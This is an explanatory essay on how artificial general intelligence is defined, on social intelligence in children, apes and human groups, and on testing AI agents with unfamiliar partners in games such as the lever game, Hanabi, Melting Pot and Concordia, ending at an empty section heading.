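*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others might get somewhat different results. The finding on efficient learning also relied on an ARC-AGI-2 contest result that newer models have far surpassed.

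### Whether human ability is general

Most of these definitions take people as the model of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that this is a mistake, because evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easy to people and chess feels hard, although chess is much the easier of the two for a computer. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that beat him are not particularly difficult to write. People also can't echolocate as bats do. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

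Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. His opponents quote him as saying that brains are "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine, they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

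Neither argument settles much. Nearly all possible problems are patternless, as the discussion of no-free-lunch theorems showed, so being unable to solve them is no real limitation. Hassabis's argument would also make a laptop with unlimited memory generally intelligent, because it could compute anything computable, but nobody would call it that. Better evidence for his side is that the same child could grow up to be a doctor, a plumber or a chess player. Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well people play chess, not on how many different things they can learn. Even echolocation isn't completely beyond people, since some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes.

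Goldfeder and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that human ability is a poor target. Many useful tasks are beyond any human, and a definition that stops at human abilities ignores them. They propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and acquire important skills that humans lack. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to a new task. Definitions based on what a system can already do, such as OpenAI's, would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

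Speed of adaptation has the same difficulty, however, because somebody must choose which new tasks to time and decide which tasks are important. The comparison must also allow for what each system knew at the start, which nobody could do for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. And exceeding humans at anything important is a harder condition than exceeding them at most valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's definition as inconsistent because he calls human intelligence "general" in only a limited sense. But his measure also rewards fast learning, so they disagree with him mainly about the word "general".

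They also argue that a system with finite energy will do worse the more tasks it spreads that energy over, and that with enough tasks, each gets almost none. This would follow if the system had to learn every task separately. But they propose that systems first learn generic knowledge about the world from unlabelled data, which can then help with many tasks. That works only because the tasks have a lot in common, and the more they have in common, the less a general system loses by covering them all.

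### General relative to what

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical version of the complaint that nobody says which tasks count. Let μ(τ) be the probability of meeting task τ, and let Π(τ, A, B) be agent A's performance on it, from 0 to 1. B is a budget that limits the agent's computing, memory, practice, time and tools. The agent's generality is its average performance,

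G(A) = Σ μ(τ) Π(τ, A, B).

Majumdar's full definition of AGI adds other requirements, including adaptation, transfer and robustness, but all of them depend on μ and B. If someone claims that a system is AGI without specifying μ and B, as Huang's post does, Majumdar considers the claim undefined rather than false.

Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on computer tasks and 0.1 on manual ones, and the pass mark is 0.5. The agent averages 0.59 and passes if computer tasks make up 70% of the distribution, but averages 0.38 and fails if they make up 40%.

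Majumdar also claims to prove that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status. In the example, reducing the share of computer tasks from 58% to 57% is enough. But the average falls only from 0.506 to 0.499, so the agent is practically as good as before, even though the verdict changes. In general, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so it can change the verdict only for an agent near the pass mark. A slight change to every task, as when an examiner rewords all the questions, is more worrying because an agent might then fail many tasks that it used to pass.

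Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. This rules out a universal test, including one that an agent runs on itself, but an examiner can still test a particular agent. The halting problem has no general solution either, yet programmers often prove that a particular program will stop. Similarly, an examiner who has fixed μ and B can draw tasks at random and estimate an agent's average to within a known margin of error.

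Someone has to choose the list of tasks, but the weights given to those tasks don't matter if a system outperforms people at every one, because it then outperforms them under any weighting. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat every other agent in this way across all computable environments, but a list of human jobs is finite. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on the weights mainly when the system, like Astra, is better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others.

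### A contested concept

Even if everyone agreed that AGI depends on a list of tasks, they might disagree about which tasks belong on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests that AGI resembles what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, such as "democracy" or "art". People who know the facts and speak the language well still disagree about how to apply these words, because the words express approval as well as describing something. If AGI is like this, better models will not end the dispute over what counts as AGI.

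The reaction to Astra fits that prediction, since Agüera y Arcas and Bach disagree about what intelligence is, not about what the model can do. The bet between Marcus and Brundage counts against it, because they agreed on ten tasks, a pass mark and a panel of judges despite having very different expectations of AI. That suggests people can agree on a test when they have a reason to, although Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success would be strong evidence, not that it would define AGI.

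Gallie also thought that the parties to such a dispute recognise a common exemplar, as many disputes about democracy look back to the same traditions. Humans seem the obvious exemplar of general intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general at all. AGI probably doesn't meet all of Gallie's conditions, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves the question open. Much of the disagreement also has simpler explanations. People use one word for several quantities, and some of them stand to gain if a particular definition wins. Saying which definition is meant deals with the first problem, and independent judges would help with the second.

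### Keeping a vague term

The Nature commentary's criterion is vague, but vague terms can still be useful. People can recognise a forest even though nobody can say exactly how many trees make one. Vague terms can also support comparisons, such as Goertzel's claim that some systems are more general than others, and give researchers a direction without defining an endpoint.

Salvaggio argues that judging machines by the appearance of intelligence is circular, because engineers design language models to produce that appearance. The problem is serious for tests that depend on an observer's impression, such as a conversation, but much less so for an unfamiliar game or a formal proof, where sounding plausible doesn't help.

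Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a vague goal can send a field in the wrong direction, for instance towards imitating people. It can also shift to suit whatever researchers have built. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term at first covered physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car, and most researchers moved to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that recent claims of success depend on redefining a term that used to emphasise flexibility and transfer to new situations.

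A vague definition of AGI does little harm when a laboratory describes its work as a step towards AGI, but it matters much more when a contract or regulation takes effect once AGI arrives, because somebody has to decide whether it has. Marcus and Brundage specified tasks, cost limits and a way of choosing judges even for a bet with at most $20,000 at stake.

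## Social intelligence in children, apes and human groups

Most definitions of AGI score a machine that works alone, and those that also test its dealings with others disagree about how much these should count. Psychologists have disagreed about the same thing in people for about a century. They use the term social intelligence for the ability to understand other people and deal with them well. Researchers have given four main answers to the question of where it fits, and different evidence would favour each:

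1. Social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to situations with other people in them. If so, scores on social tests should correlate with other mental tests about as strongly as those tests correlate with one another.
2. It is a separate ability. Social tests should then correlate mainly with one another, and some people or species should be good at dealing with others but unremarkable at everything else.
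3. It is what general intelligence grew from. Species with more demanding social lives should then have evolved greater ability overall, or children should need social skills before they can acquire most other skills.
4. It belongs to groups. A group that does well at one task should then tend to do well at others, even after allowing for how able its members are.

Some of these answers are compatible. For example, an ability could be separate today and still be what general intelligence grew from.

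### The trouble with testing social ability

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence in 1920 as the ability to understand and manage people, or "to act wisely in human relations". He distinguished it from mechanical intelligence, which deals with objects, and abstract intelligence, which deals with ideas and symbols. He noted that anyone can observe social intelligence in a nursery or a salesroom, but that it is hard to measure because a proper test needs real people for the candidate to respond to, and they won't behave the same way each time.

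Psychologists tried written tests instead. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the 1920s, included questions about how to handle awkward situations and what state of mind a remark revealed. In 1937 Thorndike's son Robert and Saul Stein reviewed the evidence and found that the scores correlated so closely with verbal intelligence that the test might measure little else. David Wechsler later concluded that social intelligence was only general intelligence applied to social situations.

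The evidence didn't really support that conclusion, because a written question about a tactless colleague also tests reading. Using pictures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, which *Speaking out of turn* describes, people look at 36 photographs of the area around someone's eyes and choose the word that best fits what the person is thinking or feeling. The options are complex states such as guilt, so a large vocabulary probably helps. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* adds that people without conditions such as autism often score near the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

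### One battery for three species

Apes and toddlers can't take written tests, so researchers have to compare them by watching what they do. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had seen the tasks before, and each took three to five hours, over several days, to complete them.

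The experiment compared two explanations of why humans can do so much that apes can't. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain improves memory, learning and reasoning of every kind, so children should outperform apes by about the same margin on physical and social problems. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for communicating and learning from others, and children use these skills to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. If so, at some age before schooling, children should be no better than apes at physical problems but already far better at social ones.

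In one physical task, the subject had to track a hidden reward as its location changed. In another, a noise indicated where the reward was. In the social tasks, the subject might have to follow the experimenter's gaze, use a cue from her to find the reward, or work out what she had tried and failed to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
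|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results supported the cultural intelligence hypothesis but not the general intelligence hypothesis.

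The tie on causality depends on a single trial, which required using a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other three causality tasks, the children beat both ape species, averaging 80% against the chimpanzees' 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The children's social advantage would then be part of a broader one. Even so, they suggest the ability may have evolved for understanding people and later spread to physical problems.

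### Whether the apes had a fair test

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected that a human experimenter puts apes at a disadvantage, especially in social tasks. The children sat with a parent, who might have given hints without meaning to, and received spoken instructions from a member of their own species. The apes were alone and confined. They also point out that wild chimpanzees learn local traditions from one another, which is hard to reconcile with the apes' score of 10% for social learning.

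Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences would have affected the physical tasks too, so they can't explain why the children were ahead only on the social ones. The experimenter's species might explain that pattern, but the children were shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and the one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference. The team also explained that apes do learn socially, but it had found that children more often copy the exact method they have seen, whereas apes often prefer to solve the problem in their own way.

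That explanation weakens the main result, because preferring to copy others is not the same as being able to learn from them. Social learning had only three trials but makes up a third of the social average. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still substantial.

Upbringing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that children have practised following pointing and gaze every day before they are tested, whereas most captive apes have had much less practice. Such practice should help with a pointing task but hardly at all with tracking a hidden reward, so it could produce the pattern that Herrmann's team found. In an earlier pointing experiment, apes did worse than children on average, but two apes raised in human cultural surroundings, an orangutan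 called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children.

Results from two apes can show that upbringing matters, but not that it accounts for the whole difference. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, also criticised the 2007 study for not controlling for how the subjects grew up, and Leavens and colleagues consider the 2011 results a refutation of that study. Tomasello and Call (2008) defend such comparisons, but they too cite evidence that captive apes, particularly those raised by humans, may have more cognitive skills than wild ones. The same question applies to domestic dogs, which do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues link this pattern to selection for living among people, but pet dogs also grow up in human homes.

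The children were also younger than the apes, at 2 years old compared with 3 to 21. The tie on physical tasks partly reflects the choice to test two-year-olds, because older children would presumably have scored higher. Wobber (2014) addresses this by comparing how children and apes develop over time. Their development differed more in the social domain than in the physical one, which supports the original conclusion.

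Another follow-up makes the tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks less informative. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that they did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Either these animals are about equally able, or the tasks are too coarse to detect differences in general ability, in which case children could be ahead of chimpanzees without scoring higher on the physical tasks.

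Differences between species also can't show whether social ability is separate within one species, which was what Thorndike's successors wanted to know. That requires comparing individuals, as psychologists do when they calculate g. In 2010 Herrmann's team did this with the children's and chimpanzees' scores in *The Structure of Individual Differences*. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks, but the chimpanzees had only one other factor, whereas the children had separate factors for physical and social problems. This is fairly direct evidence for a separate social ability in two-year-olds, although it comes from only 15 tasks, and the social tasks all required the child to respond to an adult stranger.

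### Humphrey's argument

General intelligence could have evolved from social ability, even if the two are now separate. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued for this in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976). He was puzzled that apes could solve difficult problems in laboratories when life in the wild seemed to demand so little of them. The gorillas he had watched in Rwanda had plenty of food, few predators and not much to do. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should not have maintained this ability unless the animals needed it.

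Humphrey argued that apes needed intelligence to deal with one another. They depend on their group for protection and for time to learn, but they also compete with its other members. Unlike a branch, a rival changes its behaviour to stop an ape from getting fruit, so the ape has to consider how the rival will respond to each move, as in chess. As cleverer animals have more offspring, everyone's rivals become cleverer too. The pressure to be intelligent therefore keeps rising, whereas physical problems don't get harder as animals become cleverer.

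This explains why animals might become good at social reasoning, but they would also have to apply it to other problems. Humphrey thought people do, sometimes wrongly, as when they bargain with the weather through prayer or sacrifice. Herrmann and colleagues describe a different route from social skill to general ability, which each child repeats. Children learn language, practical skills and eventually mathematics from other people, so a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities. Their hypothesis thus treats social skill as both separate from general ability and a source of it. *Culture and the development of human cognition* discusses Cecilia Heyes's disagreement with Michael Tomasello. Heyes accepts that biology and culture both matter but doubts that human minds are as specially adapted to social life as Tomasello proposes.

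### Brain size, group size and diet

Humphrey's argument became the basis of the social brain hypothesis, the idea that primates evolved large brains to cope with complex social lives. In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. *Big Cat Coalitions* notes similar correlations for whole-brain size relative to body size and, in particular, the frontal lobes.

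The main alternative to the social explanation is ecological. Fruit ripens in different places at different times, so an animal that eats it has more to remember than one that eats leaves. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), using more than 140 species. After allowing for body size and evolutionary relatedness, they found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other social measures. Fruit-eaters had brains about a quarter larger than those of leaf-eaters.

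Defenders of the social brain hypothesis replied that diet may limit brain size without being the reason large brains evolved. Brains need energy, and fruit supplies more than leaves, so a richer diet could support a large brain even if its main use were social. They also objected that the hypothesis concerns the neocortex rather than the whole brain, and that group size is a poor measure of how complicated animals' relationships are. These points are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis harder to test because researchers must choose which part of the brain and which kind of complexity to measure.

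A later analysis, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), found support for both explanations. It used methods that estimate the effects of shared ancestry and adaptation together. This matters because closely related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits, so ten species of macaque are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *Why big brains?*, a comparison of rival models for primates and carnivores, still describes much uncertainty about which pressures were responsible.

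Carnivores are useful for testing the link between sociality and brain size because some live alone and others in large groups. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports that a previously reported link disappeared when researchers left out the dog family, and that bears have relatively large brains although they are mostly solitary. As with primates, the result depends on what is measured. The study's own data showed no link between sociality and the size of the whole brain, but did show one for the cerebrum, the large upper part that includes the neocortex.

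Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested problem-solving directly. Sumatran orangutans are sociable in the wild, while their close relatives in Borneo are more solitary. They compared zoo animals of both species, kept in much the same conditions, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that opportunities to learn from others favour greater general ability. But they compared only two species, which may have differed in other ways during their evolution. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough in exploring, which could have helped them.

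### A common factor for groups

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups have a general intelligence factor similar to the g found in individuals. They randomly assigned 699 people to groups and gave each group several kinds of task, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources.

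In Woolley and colleagues' first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, with an average correlation of 0.28. A single factor, which they call c, accounted for 43% of the variance, much as g does for individuals. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer. A group's c score correlated with its result at 0.52, whereas its members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

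The 43% sounds more impressive than it is. If k tasks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor's share by this method of calculation is

[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

For five tasks, that gives 20% if they are uncorrelated and 42% if their correlation is 0.28. Woolley and colleagues also report a second method, which leaves out the variation specific to each task and reduces the share to 31%.

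The second study had 152 groups of two to five people, with an architectural design problem as the final task. For people who did the design problem alone, intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with performance. For groups, members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with performance, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Across both studies, average intelligence had a weak but significant correlation of 0.15 with c.

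Groups had higher c scores if their members did well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test (a correlation of 0.26), if they shared speaking turns more equally (0.41), and if they included more women (0.23). The last result seems to be largely due to women's higher scores on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

These correlations don't all favour the view that intelligence belongs to the group, because only a group can take turns but reading faces is an individual ability. A stronger test would move the same people from group to group. If members' performance in other groups predicted their current group's score, c would mostly reflect individual social ability.

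Critics have questioned both the collective intelligence factor and its independence from individual intelligence. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from several studies and found that one factor explained little of the variance in many of the tasks. They also noted that a few groups that made no real effort would do badly at everything, which alone could produce positive correlations between tasks. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither equal turn-taking nor the number of women improved group performance.

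Woolley's team has replicated its findings several times, but the wider evidence is weaker than the first study suggested. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task, half the figure for draughts. The true value could plausibly be between 0.10 and 0.40. Most of the studies did not control for members' individual intelligence, so they could not show that c adds anything to it. The more recent *High-performing teams* reports that researchers still disagree about whether group performance has one factor or several, and uses a simple total score to avoid assuming either. Some groups are fairly clearly better than others at a range of tasks, but this may be only the combined effect of their members' abilities.

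### Between the individual and the group

A group can be effective without helping its members achieve their own goals. Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, give the example of a researcher who wants to write highly cited papers as first author. One laboratory is cohesive but shares first authorship equally, while another is fragmented but would let her be first author more often. The cohesive laboratory may have the higher collective intelligence, but she might achieve more of her own goals in the fragmented one.

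Bingley and colleagues therefore propose the concept of socially minded intelligence, which depends on both the person and the people around them. They define it as the extent to which agents can switch between acting as individuals and acting as group members to suit the situation and serve particular goals. For example, strangers who survive a plane crash on an island do best if they can search for food in small parties, act together when they need to, and break with the group when it is making a mistake. A group whose members always act together might be good at some tasks, but it would lack this flexibility.

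For an individual in a given situation, the proposed measure is

ISMI = A × Σ (S × G),

where A is the person's own social ability, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over everyone else present. S is how far the person and each of the others see themselves as belonging together, from 0 to 1. G is how well their goals match, from −1 for opposed goals to 1 for identical ones. For a group, the measure is the average over its members of each one's social ability, identification with the group, and agreement with its goals, multiplied together.

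Suppose one person has a social ability of 0.9 and one colleague, with S and G both 0.5. Her score is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23. Another person has an ability of only 0.4 but five such colleagues, and scores 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. A person with no colleagues scores zero, whatever their ability. A person who identifies closely with people whose goals conflict with her own has a negative score, since those people are likely to lead her away from what she wants.

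A person's score can therefore rise even if the person doesn't change. Bingley and colleagues intend this, because they think a test that removes people from their usual company underrates those who normally solve problems with others. One could reply that the measure describes someone's opportunities as much as her intelligence. A carpenter can build more with better tools, but people don't usually say that buying them made her more skilled. The formula at least has separate terms for the person (A) and her surroundings (the sum).

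The individual formula also leaves out the difficulty of coordinating with others. With 100 colleagues like those in the example, the less able person would score 10, although 100 people may well be harder to work with than five. Neither formula accounts for whether anyone achieves a goal. Bingley and colleagues predict that socially minded intelligence will explain differences in performance that g and c do not. Researchers could test this by measuring all three in the same people.

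Bingley and colleagues start from Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, but each of their scores applies to a single situation. Measuring how socially intelligent a person is in general would also require choosing which companions to include and how to weight the scores.

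## Testing artificial agents with unfamiliar partners

Edward Thorndike thought social intelligence was hard to test because real people don't behave the same way each time. Researchers who test artificial agents have less trouble with this, since a program can repeat the same behavior as often as they like. But the results still depend on which partners they choose, because an agent can score almost perfectly with the partners it trained with and close to zero with unfamiliar partners that are just as capable.

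Self-play, the usual way to train agents for multiplayer games, can make them dependent on familiar partners. A learning program controls all the players and improves them together. If one player develops an arbitrary habit, the others learn to rely on it, and the team's score then depends partly on conventions that only its members know. A high score with familiar partners shows that the agents work well with one another, much as a high score on practised levels may show only that an agent has memorised them. Tests of social generalisation therefore pair agents with partners they did not train with.

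### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they score the points it is worth, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

In a game where two agents each pull one of ten levers, they score 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and 0 if they pull different levers. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Which one they settle on varies by chance, so two agents from separate training runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play steers agents away from it because a pair that trains together can score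 higher with another lever.

Having one lever worth fewer points helps strangers. If all ten were worth 1 point, nothing would distinguish one lever from another, and two strangers could expect to score only 0.1 points.

Hu and colleagues' training method, other-play, leads agents to the tenth lever. It uses the symmetries of a game, meaning the ways of swapping its labels that leave the game unchanged. Here, any of the nine 1-point levers can swap places with any other. During training, the program keeps shuffling these labels separately for each player, so the players cannot settle on a particular one of the nine. If each pulls the tenth lever with probability q, their expected reward is

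0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

If both players pull the tenth lever with probability q, their expected payoff is 0.11 when q is 0, 0.9 when q is 1, and less than 0.9 for any value in between. Always pulling the tenth lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.2. Over 30 training runs, other-play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers, while self-play agents scored 1 in training and failed with strangers.

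Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that both designers know the symmetries and that the players have no other way to tell equivalent options apart. People often have such a way. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet because some places stand out to both.

### Strangers at Hanabi

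Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can hint to a partner which of her cards have a certain colour or number. The number of hints is limited, so experienced teams agree on extra meanings for them.

Hu and colleagues used each of four methods to train 12 agents, varying the network design and the random starting point. In two of the methods, the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were safe to play or discard. The table shows the agents' average scores with their training partners and in cross-play, where they played with agents trained separately by the same method.

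| Training method | Own partner | Strangers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

The four methods score almost the same when agents play with their own partners, so those scores don't show how much the methods differ with unfamiliar partners. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Other-play prevented only codes that depend on particular colours, because colour was the only symmetry that Hu and colleagues gave it. One other-play agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

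Twenty members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. These results are preliminary, according to Hu and colleagues, but they show how much an agent's score can depend on the kind of unfamiliar partner it has. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

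A laboratory that tests an agent only with unfamiliar partners trained by the same code could therefore overestimate how well it will do with other laboratories' agents. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, looked for this error in Yokai, another cooperative game. They made 22 versions of an other-play program, varying details that independent teams might implement differently, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with unfamiliar partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, which suggests that small details of the code mattered little here. But every version used other-play and the same underlying learning algorithm, so these partners had much more in common than an agent and a human player would.

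### Familiar places, unfamiliar company

In Hanabi and the lever game, the players all want the same thing. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, also covers competition and the many situations where players' interests only partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 small two-dimensional worlds and about 85 tests.

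They call the physical part of each world, including its map, objects and rules, the substrate. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn reward by harvesting berries. The berries grow poorly if the river gets too dirty, but a player earns nothing for cleaning it. Testing a training method takes four steps:

1. Researchers use the method to train a group of agents, the focal population, in the substrate. The agents never meet the players they will face in the test.
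2. DeepMind separately trains those players, the background population, often by rewarding particular kinds of behaviour. One of its Clean Up players cleans only when others are cleaning.
3. The test puts members of both populations into the substrate together, with no further training.
4. The focal population's score is the average reward of the focal players alone.

When focal players are in the majority, the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works after a few newcomers join. Focal players in the minority may have to notice and adopt the customs of an established group. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one focal agent to find out what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

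Each player is part of the other players' environment, so researchers can create a new test by adding a new background population to an existing substrate, or game world. This takes much less work than designing another substrate, which is like designing another computer game.

Rewards vary widely between worlds, so Leibo and colleagues rescale them much as DeepMind rescaled its Atari scores, but set the lowest reward on each test to 0 and the highest to 1. The lowest usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the highest from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on that test.

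### Overfitting to one's own group

Leibo and colleagues tested two general-purpose learning algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, and one designed for settings with several agents, OPRE. They trained selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the average reward of their group.

Prosocial training sometimes overfitted agents to their own group. In Stag Hunt, cooperating brings a high reward if others cooperate too but is risky if they might not. Prosocial A3C and OPRE agents did about as well as selfish ones in this game during training, but their test scores were closer to random. They had met only cooperators, so they had not learned to defend themselves against players who took advantage of them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. To do well in both games, an agent would have to adjust how much it cooperates to suit its partners.

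Agents can also overfit by dividing labour. In a game where players carry molecules between chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well in training and in most tests, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some of them had learned specialised jobs that were useful only if other players did the rest.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 substrates and 250 tests. A modified A3C, renamed ACB, rose from last place to first among the algorithms, and OPRE fell from second to last. Agapiou and colleagues suspect the main reason was a component for rescaling rewards, which V-MPO already had in the first version and A3C lacked. If so, ACB's rise had little to do with social skill. Selfish agents still did better than prosocial ones on average, but prosocial agents now did best in Stag Hunt, so prosocial training had not made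 their earlier failure there inevitable.

In several groups of worlds, including a cooking game and a version of rock-paper-scissors, every method scored close to a random agent in the tests. In one cooking test, an agent that acted at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent background players.

High scores can also mislead. None of the agents learned to cooperate in a game called Coins, but their rescaled scores looked good because the random agent had done so badly. For example, if the random agent earns −100, the best agent 10 and a mediocre one 0, the mediocre agent's rescaled score is 100/110, or 91%.

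The focal score also excludes the background players' rewards. Leibo and colleagues found that background players earned more on average when their visitors were prosocial. A test that counted these rewards would rank prosocial agents higher, which could make sense if the background players stand in for the people a machine will work among.

### Language models in mixed company

Melting Pot's agents see coloured pixels and cannot talk. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to language models in a 2024 contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They extended Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence, which refers to a wide range of environments, to include a wide range of fellow players.

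Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a game master describes events to the players and decides what follows from their actions. The contest had five settings:

- friends agree on a pub
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Entrants could practise on public versions of these. The organisers then tested the entries in 14 unseen scenarios, with different times, places and fellow players. All entries had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the harness around it.

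The 25 entries averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst result theoretically possible) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' own baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the abilities it seemed to need. Other things being equal, scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion. The organisers inferred these abilities from their own labels, so an entry counted as good at persuasion if it did well in scenarios they had labelled as needing it.

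In the logs, agents got distracted, made selfish decisions and lost track of their goals. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the limits of the language model. Several entrants also reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests that the agents had overfitted to those scenarios. The contest used a single small model from 2024, so it is better evidence about how to build such a test than about what current models can do.

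### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

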